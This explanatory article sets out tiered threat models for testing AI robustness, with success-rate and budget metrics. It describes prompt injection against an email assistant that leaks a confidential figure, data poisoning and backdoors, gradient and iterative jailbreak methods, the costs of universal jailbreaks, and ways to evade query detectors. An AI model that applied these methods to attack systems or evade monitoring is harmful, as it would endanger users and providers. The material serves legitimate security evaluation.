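# Tiered threat models for adversarial robustness: attack types, budgets and the comparison of success rates

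## What is a tiered threat model?

A tiered threat model is a way of testing the security of an AI system against several attackers instead of one. Before the test begins, the testers specify what each attacker wants, what they can see and change, and how many tries they get. Then the testers measure how often each attacker succeeds. The method comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and it applies to image classifiers as well as chatbots. A system that resists a casual attacker may fail against a patient one, so testing against only one of them doesn't show how the system would do against the other.

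### One assistant, several attackers

Consider an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), which takes in and generates text. The assistant reads its owner's mailbox, summarises it on request, and can call tools, meaning that some of its output goes to other software as commands to send or delete a message. Anyone who knows the owner's address can give the model text to read by sending an email.

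One attacker is a stranger who can send only one email, hoping that the model will mistake its text for an instruction and send a confidential figure to an outside address. A persistent attacker wants the same figure but tries hundreds of variants of the email, rewording each based on the result of the last. A third attacker can slip examples into the model's training data or has a copy of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

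*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on a system very close to this one. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, about 550 each, to get a simulated assistant to send an email that its user had not asked for. In the last of four scenarios, the email had to include a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences missed it, and the model called the sending tool with the right arguments. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which of these stages they had passed, but they never saw the model's output or the exact name of the tool. Attacks of this kind are also a danger outside contests, and Microsoft has issued an entry for one by email, CVE-2025-32711, in the public register of software flaws.

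### From threat model to tier

A threat model typically consists of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. The guide argues that these assumptions should be written down because a scientific claim must be open to refutation. If the makers of the email assistant claim that it "resists attack" without saying which attacks count, they can dismiss any break as out of scope, and no experiment could contradict them. A critic could also refute the claim just by imagining an attacker who already runs the mail server.

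Two papers on email assistants give examples of the assumptions in a threat model. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants to divert the assistant from its task or confuse it with convoluted instructions. The attacker knows only public information, including published attack methods, has no access to the weights or the application's internal design, and can only write and send email. The attacker in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) also controls only the content of the emails and has no control over the victim's device, password, mail server or prompts. That paper adds that the permissions the owner has granted to the assistant limit the damage. No attacker can make the assistant delete messages if it is unable to delete them, so a threat model has to describe the target as well as the adversary.

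The stranger and the persistent attacker have almost the same goals, knowledge and capabilities. Both want the figure and can only send email. They differ in their budgets and in the feedback that a larger budget makes possible. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, between attackers who cannot query the target before the final attempt and attackers who can query it and adjust. They note that rate limits, fees or the fear of arousing suspicion may still limit how many queries the second group can make.

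An attack on a system like the assistant is naturally measured in target calls, or queries. Each target call is one response generated by the system under attack. The query budget is the maximum number of target calls an attacker may use per goal. Other attacks are measured in other resources, such as planted documents or computing time.

An adversary tier is one attacker in a test, defined by goal, access, attack type and budget. The email example has four tiers because an attacker who can alter the training data has different capabilities from one who has the weights. The budgets in the table are only examples, and where to draw the boundaries is a separate question.

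| Tier | Goal | Access | Attack type | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Get a confidential figure sent out | Can send email, sees no result | Prompt injection, static | 1 target call |
| Persistent attacker | The same | Can send email, learns how each try fared | Prompt injection, adaptive | 500 target calls |
| Data poisoner | The same, whenever a chosen phrase appears | Can add training examples, can send email | Data poisoning | 100 planted examples, 1 target call |
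| Weight holder | The same | Has a copy of the weights, can send email | Gradient-based search | 1,000 search steps, 1 target call |

In a static attack, the attacker writes the attack beforehand and does not change it in response to the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack around the defence or revises it after seeing the target's responses. Changing any cell in a row creates a different tier with its own success rate.

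### The standard vocabulary

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines most of these terms. It is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, and the current edition dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. Budget is not a separate criterion, which is one reason two attacks can share a place in the taxonomy and still differ greatly in strength.

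For generative systems, the taxonomy lists four kinds of goal. An attacker may want to make the assistant unusable (an availability breakdown), make it act against its purpose, for instance by giving false summaries (an integrity violation), extract private information (a privacy compromise), or bypass restrictions on its output (misuse enablement). The taxonomy also lists four capabilities. Query access lets the attacker submit inputs to the model, and resource control lets them alter documents or web pages that the model will read. The other two are control of the training data and control of the model itself. The stranger with the email has resource control but no query access. The target calls in such an attack are the assistant's responses to its owner while the hostile email is in its context, and the attacker may never see any of them.

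**Prompt injection** means that a third party places instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. It works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues compare to the one behind SQL injection, an attack on databases. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The user is therefore the attacker in a jailbreak, but often the victim in a prompt injection. Someone has to read a jailbroken answer to decide whether it is harmful, whereas a simple program can check whether an injection made the assistant send a forbidden email. The two can overlap, because an injected email can use jailbreak techniques. NIST's term "prompt injection" covers both a direct form, which the user types, and an indirect form, which arrives through outside content. Papers on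 email agents often use the term to mean the indirect form.

**Data poisoning** means planting examples in the data that a model is trained on or retrieves, so that it later misbehaves. NIST distinguishes between poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, targeted poisoning that changes its behaviour on a few chosen inputs, and backdoors that have no effect until a trigger appears. A backdoored email assistant, for example, would work normally until a message contained the chosen phrase. A backdoor attacker therefore needs to influence both the training data and what the model reads later, which is why the data poisoner in the table can also send email. Many assistants look up documents in a store before they answer. Planting a document there is harder to classify, because it doesn't change the training data. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as indirect prompt injection, though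 they also call it "knowledge base poisoning". A test report that gives a poisoning rate should specify which of these two data sets the attacker could alter.

**Gradient-based attacks** use the gradient of a model's loss to find a harmful change to an input. The loss measures how far the model's output is from a specified output, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In projected gradient descent, a common method, the attacker computes the gradient, moves the input a small step in the direction that helps the attack, brings it back within the permitted change if it has gone too far, and repeats. Suya and colleagues write this limit as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the input and ε is the perturbation size, the largest change allowed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered image gets any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack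 succeeds only if it gets the label the attacker chose. This method suits images because pixel values vary almost continuously. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so attackers on language models use gradients as a guide to which pieces of text to swap.

**Black-box and white-box access** describe how much of the system an attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also has the model's weights and gradients. NIST's stricter definition of white-box access also includes the training data and the model's design, with a range of "gray-box" cases in between. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume they do in order to measure how a system performs in the worst case. Black-box access also varies, because a service may return only its top answer, scores for a few answers, or scores for all of them, and each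 extra score helps the attacker. An attacker without the weights can also optimise an attack against a surrogate model they control, then try the result on the real target. Being able to see the weights doesn't let an attacker change the deployed model. Someone who steals a copy of the assistant's model can study it, but the owner's assistant still runs the original.

### Attack success rate

A test gives each tier a list of goals, which are things the attacker tries to make the system do. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an attack has succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals on which an attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. The two shares can differ when an attacker may try more than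 once per goal.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give a definition that builds the number of tries into the measure. They wrote it for jailbreaks, but it carries over to the email assistant unchanged. For each of n goals the attacker may make up to k target calls, and may use earlier responses in writing the next attempt. The judge marks every response 1 for success or 0 for failure. Then

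ASR@k = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if at least one of the first k responses for goal i earned a 1, and 0 if none did. In words, ASR@k is the share of goals achieved at least once within k target calls. Work on a goal stops at the first success.

The following invented results come from one attacker with ten goals and up to five calls per goal. A dash marks a call the attacker no longer needed.

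| Goal | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a set phrase to an outside address | no | yes | – | – | – |
| 2. Forward an invoice | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3. Leave a meeting out of the summary | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 4. Send out a profit figure | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5. Delete a message | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 6. Put a false deadline in the summary | yes | – | – | – | – |
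| 7. Forward the contact list | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8. Draft a reply to the attacker | no | no | yes | – | – |
| 9. Mark a security warning as read | no | yes | – | – | – |
| 10. Change the owner's signature | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Goals achieved so far** | **2** | **4** | **5** | **5** | **6** |

At k = 1 the attacker has achieved two of ten goals, so ASR@1 is 20%. At k = 5 it has achieved six, so ASR@5 is 60%. The assistant, emails and judge are the same in both cases. Plotting the bottom row against k gives the budget curve, which here runs through 20, 40, 50, 50 and 60%. The attacker made 34 calls in all and six of them worked, so the success rate per attempt is 18%. Abdelnabi and colleagues report this kind of rate for their contest, dividing successful submissions by all submissions. It isn't directly comparable to ASR@k, because it is a share of attempts rather than of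 goals.

Which figure matters to an owner depends on who is writing the emails. The 60% applies to an attacker who can come back four times. The 20% is a better estimate for the stranger, but only a rough one, because someone with a single chance might write a different email from a persistent attacker's first try. Neither figure shows whether an attacker with 500 calls could achieve the four goals that were not achieved here.

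A figure such as "60% attack success" is therefore incomplete without the attacker's budget and a definition of success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a backdoor that makes a system do what the attacker chose and a visual patch that only makes it perform worse. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers start from different assumptions and methods.

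A success rate reported with its budget can still miss large differences between attacks if it covers only one budget. Suppose a second attack on the same ten goals also achieves goals 3 and 6 on the first call, and then nothing more. Its ASR@1 is 20%, like the first attack's, and its ASR@5 is still 20%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this pattern in attackers who sample many attempts. Two attackers with similar single-attempt success rates can need very different numbers of attempts to reach the same level of success. The paper therefore proposes reporting the predicted number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a stated rate, such as 90% of the goals.

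## How is an attacker's budget counted?

Testers count an attacker's budget in several units, and the same attack can have a small budget in one and a large budget in another. The most common unit is the target call. Others are calls to the attacker's own model, floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs), money, and hours of expert work. Suppose someone attacking the email assistant has another LLM write fifty drafts and sends only the best one. The attack uses one target call and at least fifty calls to the attacker's model. The computing may cost a few cents, but the total cost is much higher if a skilled person spent an afternoon writing the drafting model's instructions.

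### Target calls

The Fair-ASR protocol, which He and colleagues published in August 2026, measures an attacker's budget in target calls and counts one call for every response that the target generates independently. Refusals and replies that a filter blocks count the same as successes. If one request to the service returns ten sampled responses, it counts as ten calls. Some attacks have a warm-up phase in which they explore the target before starting on a goal, and those responses count too. Without such rules, an attack that samples ten responses at each of ten steps could report ten queries after a hundred chances to succeed. He and colleagues log calls to the attacker's model and to the judge separately.

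Because work on a goal stops at the first success, two attacks with the same budget may use very different amounts of it. The protocol therefore also reports average target calls (ATC):

ATC@B = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Here B is the query budget and cᵢ is the number of the call that first achieved goal i, or B if no call did. The invented attacker in the previous section made 34 calls on ten goals with a budget of five, which gives an ATC of 3.4. ATC figures are comparable only at the same budget. If that attacker had continued to a budget of 100 without achieving any more goals, the success rate would still be 60%, but the ATC would be 41.4, because each of the four failures would count as 100 calls.

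An attack that uses a fixed list of ready-made prompts can run out of prompts before it reaches its budget. He et al. set the target's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so repeating a prompt gives nothing new. An attack with eight templates therefore ends after eight calls. The paper reports the attack's success rate at that point, uses the same figure for any larger budget, and gives no ATC.

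The main measure of an attacker's budget is the number of calls to the target, for three reasons. Every black-box attack has to query the target, but only some use an attacker model, a judge or gradients. Access to the target is also limited, because commercial services set quotas and may warn or suspend an account that keeps sending hostile queries. Finally, testers can count calls on any system, including one whose design is secret.

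Results from He and colleagues show why a separate log of attacker calls is useful. They ran 11 jailbreak attacks on five models, with up to 100 target calls per goal. ReNeLLM, in which an attacker model rewrites the request, achieved 98.7% of the goals on average with an ATC of 3.9. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, achieved 81.3% with an ATC of 42.5. ReNeLLM made about a tenth as many target calls, but it checks each rewritten prompt before sending it and may go through ten rewrites before one target call. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls. In a further test with a limit of 20 target calls, another attack, TAP, averaged almost 50 attacker calls per goal. No attack that relied on an attacker model used the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success, and which attack leads can also depend on the budget.

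Target calls also vary in size, since a prompt of fifty words and one of fifty pages each count as one call. He et al. acknowledge that their measure leaves out the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), the price of access and the labour of writing templates by hand. Their protocol doesn't yet cover attacks that span several conversation turns.

### Floating-point operations

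Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measure the attacker's budget by computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). They take the idea from classical security, which rates a system by its work factor, the computational effort an adversary needs to break it. They argue for FLOPs because attack steps can differ in how much computation they require.

The count starts from the standard approximation that a model performs about 2NL operations to read or write L tokens, where N is its number of parameters (its weights). The factor of two arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

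Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this to three jailbreak attacks. At each step, the template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, the target responds, and a judge reads the response:

template step = 2·N(target)·L(response) + 2·N(judge)·L(judge's input)

The iterative attack, PAIR, has an attacker model rewrite the prompt in light of the last response, which adds one term:

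iterative step = template step + 2·N(attacker)·L(attacker's text)

The gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to propose changes to the prompt and then tests 128 of them on the target before it generates one response:

gradient step = template step + (128 + 3)·2·N(target)·L(prompt)

The 3 is the charge for the gradient itself, two forward passes' worth for the backward pass and half as much again for overheads.

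For a target with 7 billion parameters, generating a response of 250 tokens takes 2 × 7 billion × 250, or 3.5 trillion operations (3.5 TFLOPs). With a prompt of 100 tokens, the search in one gradient step takes another 183 TFLOPs. Steps with and without this search each produce one response from the target, so they count equally if the budget is measured in generated responses.

The risk-compute curve is a budget curve with a different horizontal axis. Ehghaghi and colleagues let each attack run for up to ten steps. For every number of steps, they plot the average computation per goal so far against the share of goals achieved. From the curve they read C@0.5, the average computation at the first point where the attack has achieved at least half the goals. If it never gets that far, C@0.5 is infinite. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the 200 goals of HarmBench, a public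 set of harmful requests:

| Attack | C@0.5 (TFLOPs) | Success rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (GCG) | 399.7 | 73% |
| Iterative (PAIR) | 38.9 | 97% |
| Template | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack needed 17.5 times as much computation as the templates to achieve half the goals, a gap that the success rates of 73% and 94% don't show. The iterative attack eventually achieved slightly more goals than the templates, but the templates needed about 40% less computation to achieve half the goals.

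The absolute figures need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the formulas. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, so a single judgement should take about 29 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 given for the entire template attack. The published totals seem to include less compute for the judge than the formula implies. A gradient step takes about six times as much compute as a template step if the judge is counted in full, and over fifty times as much if it is left out. It is also debatable whether the judge belongs in the attacker's budget, since a real attacker can often tell whether the attack worked by reading the answer.

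Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because time depends on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, had already used total FLOPs for the same reason. They replaced one attack's one-minute time limit because it would allow more work on a faster machine. They also found that not all the attacks used their full computing budget, because each had its own stopping rule.

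### Calls against computation

He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can calculate the FLOPs for a closed model, since N is secret. They also object to adding up resources that an attacker cannot exchange for one another. For example, about 400 TFLOPs is enough for either two gradient steps on a private copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which no one else will notice, or more than a hundred responses from the same model running as a public service, where the provider may suspend the account.

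Ehghaghi and colleagues object that counting queries treats them all as requiring equal resources. An attacker who spends a week of computing time on a private model and then sends one prompt to the target has made only one target call. In their view, a defence that forces attackers to spend that week may have succeeded, because a real attacker weighs the effort against the payoff. A count of target calls leaves out this benefit.

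The study's measure has a weakness, because it counts the computation of running the target toward the attacker's budget. In a black-box attack, the provider does that computation and the attacker pays whatever the provider charges. Under this measure, a larger model looks more robust simply because it takes more computation to run. C@0.5 for the gradient attack rises from 20.0 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study, with half a billion parameters, to 399.7 TFLOPs on the one with 7 billion. Much of that twentyfold increase would occur even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both models. Some of the gain in robustness is real, since the success rate after ten steps falls from 99% to 73%.

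Target calls are the better unit for an attacker who can reach the system only through its public interface, because the provider controls how many calls that attacker gets. FLOPs are better for an attacker who has the weights and makes a single call at the end, because counting calls would miss nearly all of the computation. Evaluators who test both attackers should log both quantities without converting one into the other.

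### Money and expert hours

People who don't know what a FLOP is can still understand a budget counted in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and, in July 2026, tested 1,000 random combinations of them on four leading models. Sixty-three of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $58 and $278 for each one found.

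No combination was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A search that finds nothing can still support a lower bound on an attacker's cost, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, puts that bound at $14,000 for an attacker using the same method. The summary notes that the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices.

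The dollar figures assume random search and don't account for the attacker's skill. When experts chose the combinations, Timm and colleagues found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 500 attempts. A price based on random search can therefore overstate the difficulty for an expert attacker, unless the expert's time is expensive.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures that time directly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of one of its attack teams, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, a difference that the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives as a factor of 40. In the most recent figure, from May 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking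 tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

These times don't show a trend, because they vary widely with the model and the type of request. Davies reported that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across providers, the time for the latest models ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Comparing the six hours needed to get hacking tips in 2026 with the earlier seven-hour result therefore can't establish whether safeguards had become weaker. The times also depend on the attacker, and this team had two years of practice and its own software. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and was looking for a better one.

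### Search costs and the reuse problem

Davies's team broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew, so that time excludes the work of inventing the attack. The seven hours for the later model include the search for an attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement", but some of the difference may be because a ready-made attack was available for only the earlier model.

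The same problem arises in every unit. Suppose the persistent attacker in the email example uses 500 target calls to find a wording that makes the assistant send out the confidential figure, and then publishes it. A stranger who copies the wording needs one email. If the testers count only the stranger's calls, they record a budget of one and omit the 500 calls used in the search.

A budget is clearer when it separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. If the search takes S calls and each use takes c, then using the attack for n goals takes S + nc calls in total, or S/n + c per goal. If S is 500 and c is 1, a single goal takes 501 calls, but a hundred goals take six calls each. The more widely an attack works, the less its search effort matters to each person who uses it.

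A query budget of 20 calls applies to each goal separately, whereas FAR.AI's $58 is a one-time budget for finding a method that works on most requests in a domain. An attacker with a hundred requests would spend 58 cents per request on the search, plus the price of submitting each one. Converting the 20 calls into dollars would therefore not make the two budgets comparable.

Neither Fair-ASR nor the FLOP accounting fully solves the problem. Fair-ASR counts an attack's warm-up on the target, but not the work people did before the test. For example, one ready-made template achieved 62% of the goals on its first call to Llama-3.1-8B, but the budget doesn't include the work of designing it.

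Ehghaghi and colleagues ran into the problem when they used a surrogate model. They optimised prompts with the gradient attack on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed system. The prompts achieved only 15% of the goals. But the search ran on a much smaller model, which takes less compute, and anyone who has the finished prompts can reuse them with only the compute needed to generate a response.

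Reusing an attack doesn't always work so well. Timm and colleagues expected public prompts to be less effective when copied word for word, because developers patch their systems against widely circulated attacks, so they reused the underlying techniques and wrote new text. An attacker who does this avoids most of the search but still has some work to do. A test report can show this saving by stating whether the attack already existed, how much effort the search took, if known, and how many goals the testers spread that effort over.

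### Why some queries are worth more than others

Even when two attackers make the same number of target calls, they may learn very different amounts. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured the effect on an image classifier. Their attacker had to make the classifier give a picture a particular wrong label, with a perturbation size ε of 0.05. The authors varied what the classifier returned for each query:

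| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows come from 1,000 images each and the last from 100. Ilyas and colleagues set very high query limits to see how many queries each attack would need, so the success rates apply to attackers willing to make far more queries than most.

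An attacker who sees the probability of every label can estimate the gradient without the model's weights. They send the model copies of the image with slight random noise, observe how the probability of the desired label changes, and average the results to estimate which direction raises it. An attacker who sees only the top label and its probability can't see the desired label's probability when another label ranks first. They have to start from an image that the model already gives the desired label and gradually move it closer to the original while keeping that label.

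An attacker who gets only a label has no probabilities to compare. Ilyas and colleagues instead measured how stable the desired label was, by adding random noise to an image many times and checking how often the classifier still returned that label. Each estimate takes many queries, whereas the attacker in the first row gets a more precise number from one. The median number of queries therefore rises by a factor of more than 200. One commercial classifier at the time charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the median attack would cost less than $30 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone.

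Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general rule for language models. They treat each response as a noisy signal about something the attacker wants to know, such as whether a prompt gets past the model's refusals. The leakage I is the mutual information between the two, meaning the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the response reduces the attacker's uncertainty. If the attacker accepts a probability q of failure, the number of queries N must satisfy

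N ≥ log₂(1/q) / I

For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/q) is about 6.6. An attacker who learns a hundredth of a bit per response would need at least 664 queries, and one who learns a tenth of a bit would need at least 66. The permitted failure rate has a smaller effect, since cutting it from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the minimum number of queries.

The formula can't be exactly right as a lower limit. If a response reveals with certainty which of two equally likely possibilities is true, it leaks one bit and a single query is enough, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for a 1% failure rate. The formula is more reliable as a scaling law for small leakage, where halving what each response reveals roughly doubles the queries needed.

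Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, and recover text it had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen.

Leaked information helped adaptive attackers much more than non-adaptive ones, who don't use it to change their next prompt. When Kaneko and Baldwin plotted queries against leakage on logarithmic scales, adaptive attacks gave slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for the seven models, very close to the −1 that the rule predicts. The slopes for non-adaptive attacks ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

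A description of a query budget should include the feedback the attacker receives. In the email contest, participants saw results for each stage of the attack, so they could tell which part to work on next. Someone who sends 500 emails and never hears back has as many attempts as a participant who sends 500, but can't use the results of earlier emails to improve later ones.

### Rate limits and the detection of repeated queries

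A large query budget is realistic only if the provider lets an attacker send that many queries. Rate limits determine how long an attack takes. At one query per second, the median attack in Ilyas and colleagues' best-informed setting takes a little over three hours, while the median attack in their label-only setting takes a month. If testers give an attacker 10,000 queries, readers need to know the query rate and the number of accounts to judge whether a real attacker could send them.

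Providers can also detect an attack from its queries, because attacks on image classifiers send long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) built a detector that stores a compact fingerprint of each incoming image and flags any new image that matches an earlier one too closely. The attacks they tested usually needed thousands of queries, but the detector caught most of them after two to six. An attack that started from a picture of the desired label took just under 40 queries to detect on average. When the system rejected every query it flagged, the success rate fell to zero, even for attackers who persisted. Opening new accounts didn't help attackers avoid detection, because the detector compares images regardless of who sent them.

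Attacks are harder to detect in text than in images. As *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains, an attacker can reword a prompt freely, so a detector has to compare meanings instead of pixels. Similarity alone is not evidence of an attack, because many harmless users of language models also send similar requests. The detector also has to track all users' traffic together, since an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. The paper concludes that grouping similar queries will not stop attackers who refine a jailbreak over many attempts.

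Detection still affects how testers should count queries. If a service closes an account after 30 suspicious queries, an attacker with one account has a budget of about 30, whatever the test allows. An attacker with a hundred accounts has about 3,000, but must also pay for the accounts. These limits don't apply to a search on a surrogate model or a stolen copy of the weights, because the provider sees only the finished attack. When an attack arrives by email, the assistant's owner makes the calls to the target model, so the attacker's budget depends on how many messages the mail filter lets through and how often the owner asks the assistant to read them.

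## How are tiers defined, and what is each meant to reveal?

Testers define each tier by an attack type, a level of access and a budget. The budget alone is not enough, because an attacker who reads every response can do far more with 300 target calls than one who sees none. An attacker who plants a document for the system to read later has little in common with either. Most of the possible combinations have no natural order from weakest to strongest.

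### Why tiers form a grid

Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks in their survey along four axes. One is whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt. Another is what each query returns, which may be a label, scores for the top few labels or scores for all of them. The other two are how closely the attacker's initial data matches the target's training data and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

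Attackers who differ on only one axis are easy to rank, but attackers who differ on several may not be, because each can have something the other lacks. For example, one attacker sees only labels but has a large sample of the target's training data, enough to build a good surrogate model. Another has no data but sees every score and can estimate gradients from the responses.

The axes give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. The gaps include the case where the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they think may be the most relevant case in practice. Researchers have neglected these cases, so the lack of published attacks is not evidence that systems are safe in them.

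The survey leaves out data poisoning, and covering more attack types means measuring budgets in more units. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a limit of the same form, d(δ) ≤ ε, for prompt injection and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error). For an injection, d measures the complexity of the added instructions. For an adversarial example, it measures how far the input has moved from the original, so one budget can't be converted into the other.

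A single attack type may need more than one budget. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) studies attackers who query a strong model and train a weaker one on its answers. It specifies each attacker by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and the interface, meaning what the service accepts and returns. The paper tests a defence that slightly corrupts the strong model's answers to make them less useful for training. The defence's designers had allowed attackers one query per prompt and reported that it cut the weaker model's accuracy by about 40%.

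Libon and colleagues tested the defence on the same 5,231 maths problems and found that this figure overstated its protection even in the designers' own tier. Attackers who deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training recovered much of the lost accuracy without any extra queries. In a tier with twice as many queries, attackers could ask again when an answer was wrong, and they recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the defence's three mildest settings. Letting them supply the first word of each answer added about five percentage points at every query budget. The defence's measured strength therefore depended on both the tier and how fully the attacker used what that tier allowed.

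### Dominance between tiers

Some tiers can still be ranked. Tier A dominates tier B if attackers in both have the same goal and A allows everything that B allows. A tier that allows 500 emails dominates one that allows a single email, provided it gives the attacker at least the same feedback, because the attacker can send one email and stop.

In symbols, let S(A) be the set of attacks that tier A permits, and let V(A) be the highest success rate that any attack in S(A) can reach. If S(B) is contained in S(A), then

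V(A) ≥ V(B)

because the best attack in B is also available in A. To call one tier stronger than another, a tester has to show that this containment holds. More of one resource doesn't make up for less of another.

An attacker with 300 black-box queries and an attacker with one poisoned document can't be ranked in this way. The first can revise a prompt after each response but can't change the documents that the assistant consults, while the second can change a document but gets no responses to learn from. Suppose one company's assistant blocks an account after 20 suspicious queries but reads any uploaded file, and another company's has no query limit but reads only files that an employee has approved. The first company's assistant will probably do better against the queries, and the second company's against the document. If testers called one of these attacks the "harder" tier, they would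 be deciding which company did better before running the test.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one. That is true if the white-box attacker can also query the complete system as often as the black-box attacker can. In the email example, the weight holder can rehearse on a copy of the model, but the copy doesn't include the company's mail filter, and they can send only one email to the real system. The persistent attacker can send 500. Neither attacker has all of the other's capabilities unless the testers give the weight holder 500 emails too.

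A real ladder appears in an evaluation by Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. SHIELD defends an image classifier by compressing each image at randomly varying quality and taking a majority vote among four models. Cornelius and colleagues defined four attackers, each of whom knows at least as much as the one before:

- The weakest knows only the design of the models.
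- The next also knows the defence and its settings.
- The third also has the weights of some of the four models.
- The strongest has all the weights.

SHIELD's designers had tested only the weakest attacker, who lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16.3%. The strongest attacker made the classifier mislabel 983 of 1,000 images, 643 of them with the label the attacker had chosen. Cornelius and colleagues also used a stronger attack method than the designers had, so the attacker's extra knowledge doesn't account for the whole difference.

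### What each level tests

A **low budget** tests exposure to attackers who typically copy a published attack or send a single message of their own. A high success rate is alarming because almost anyone could do the same. A low success rate is weak evidence of security because a filter that recognises the wording of known attacks could achieve it.

With a **medium budget**, the attacker can study the defence, see some results and change the attack. The budget should allow several rounds of revision, and the number of calls this takes depends on how much each response reveals. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

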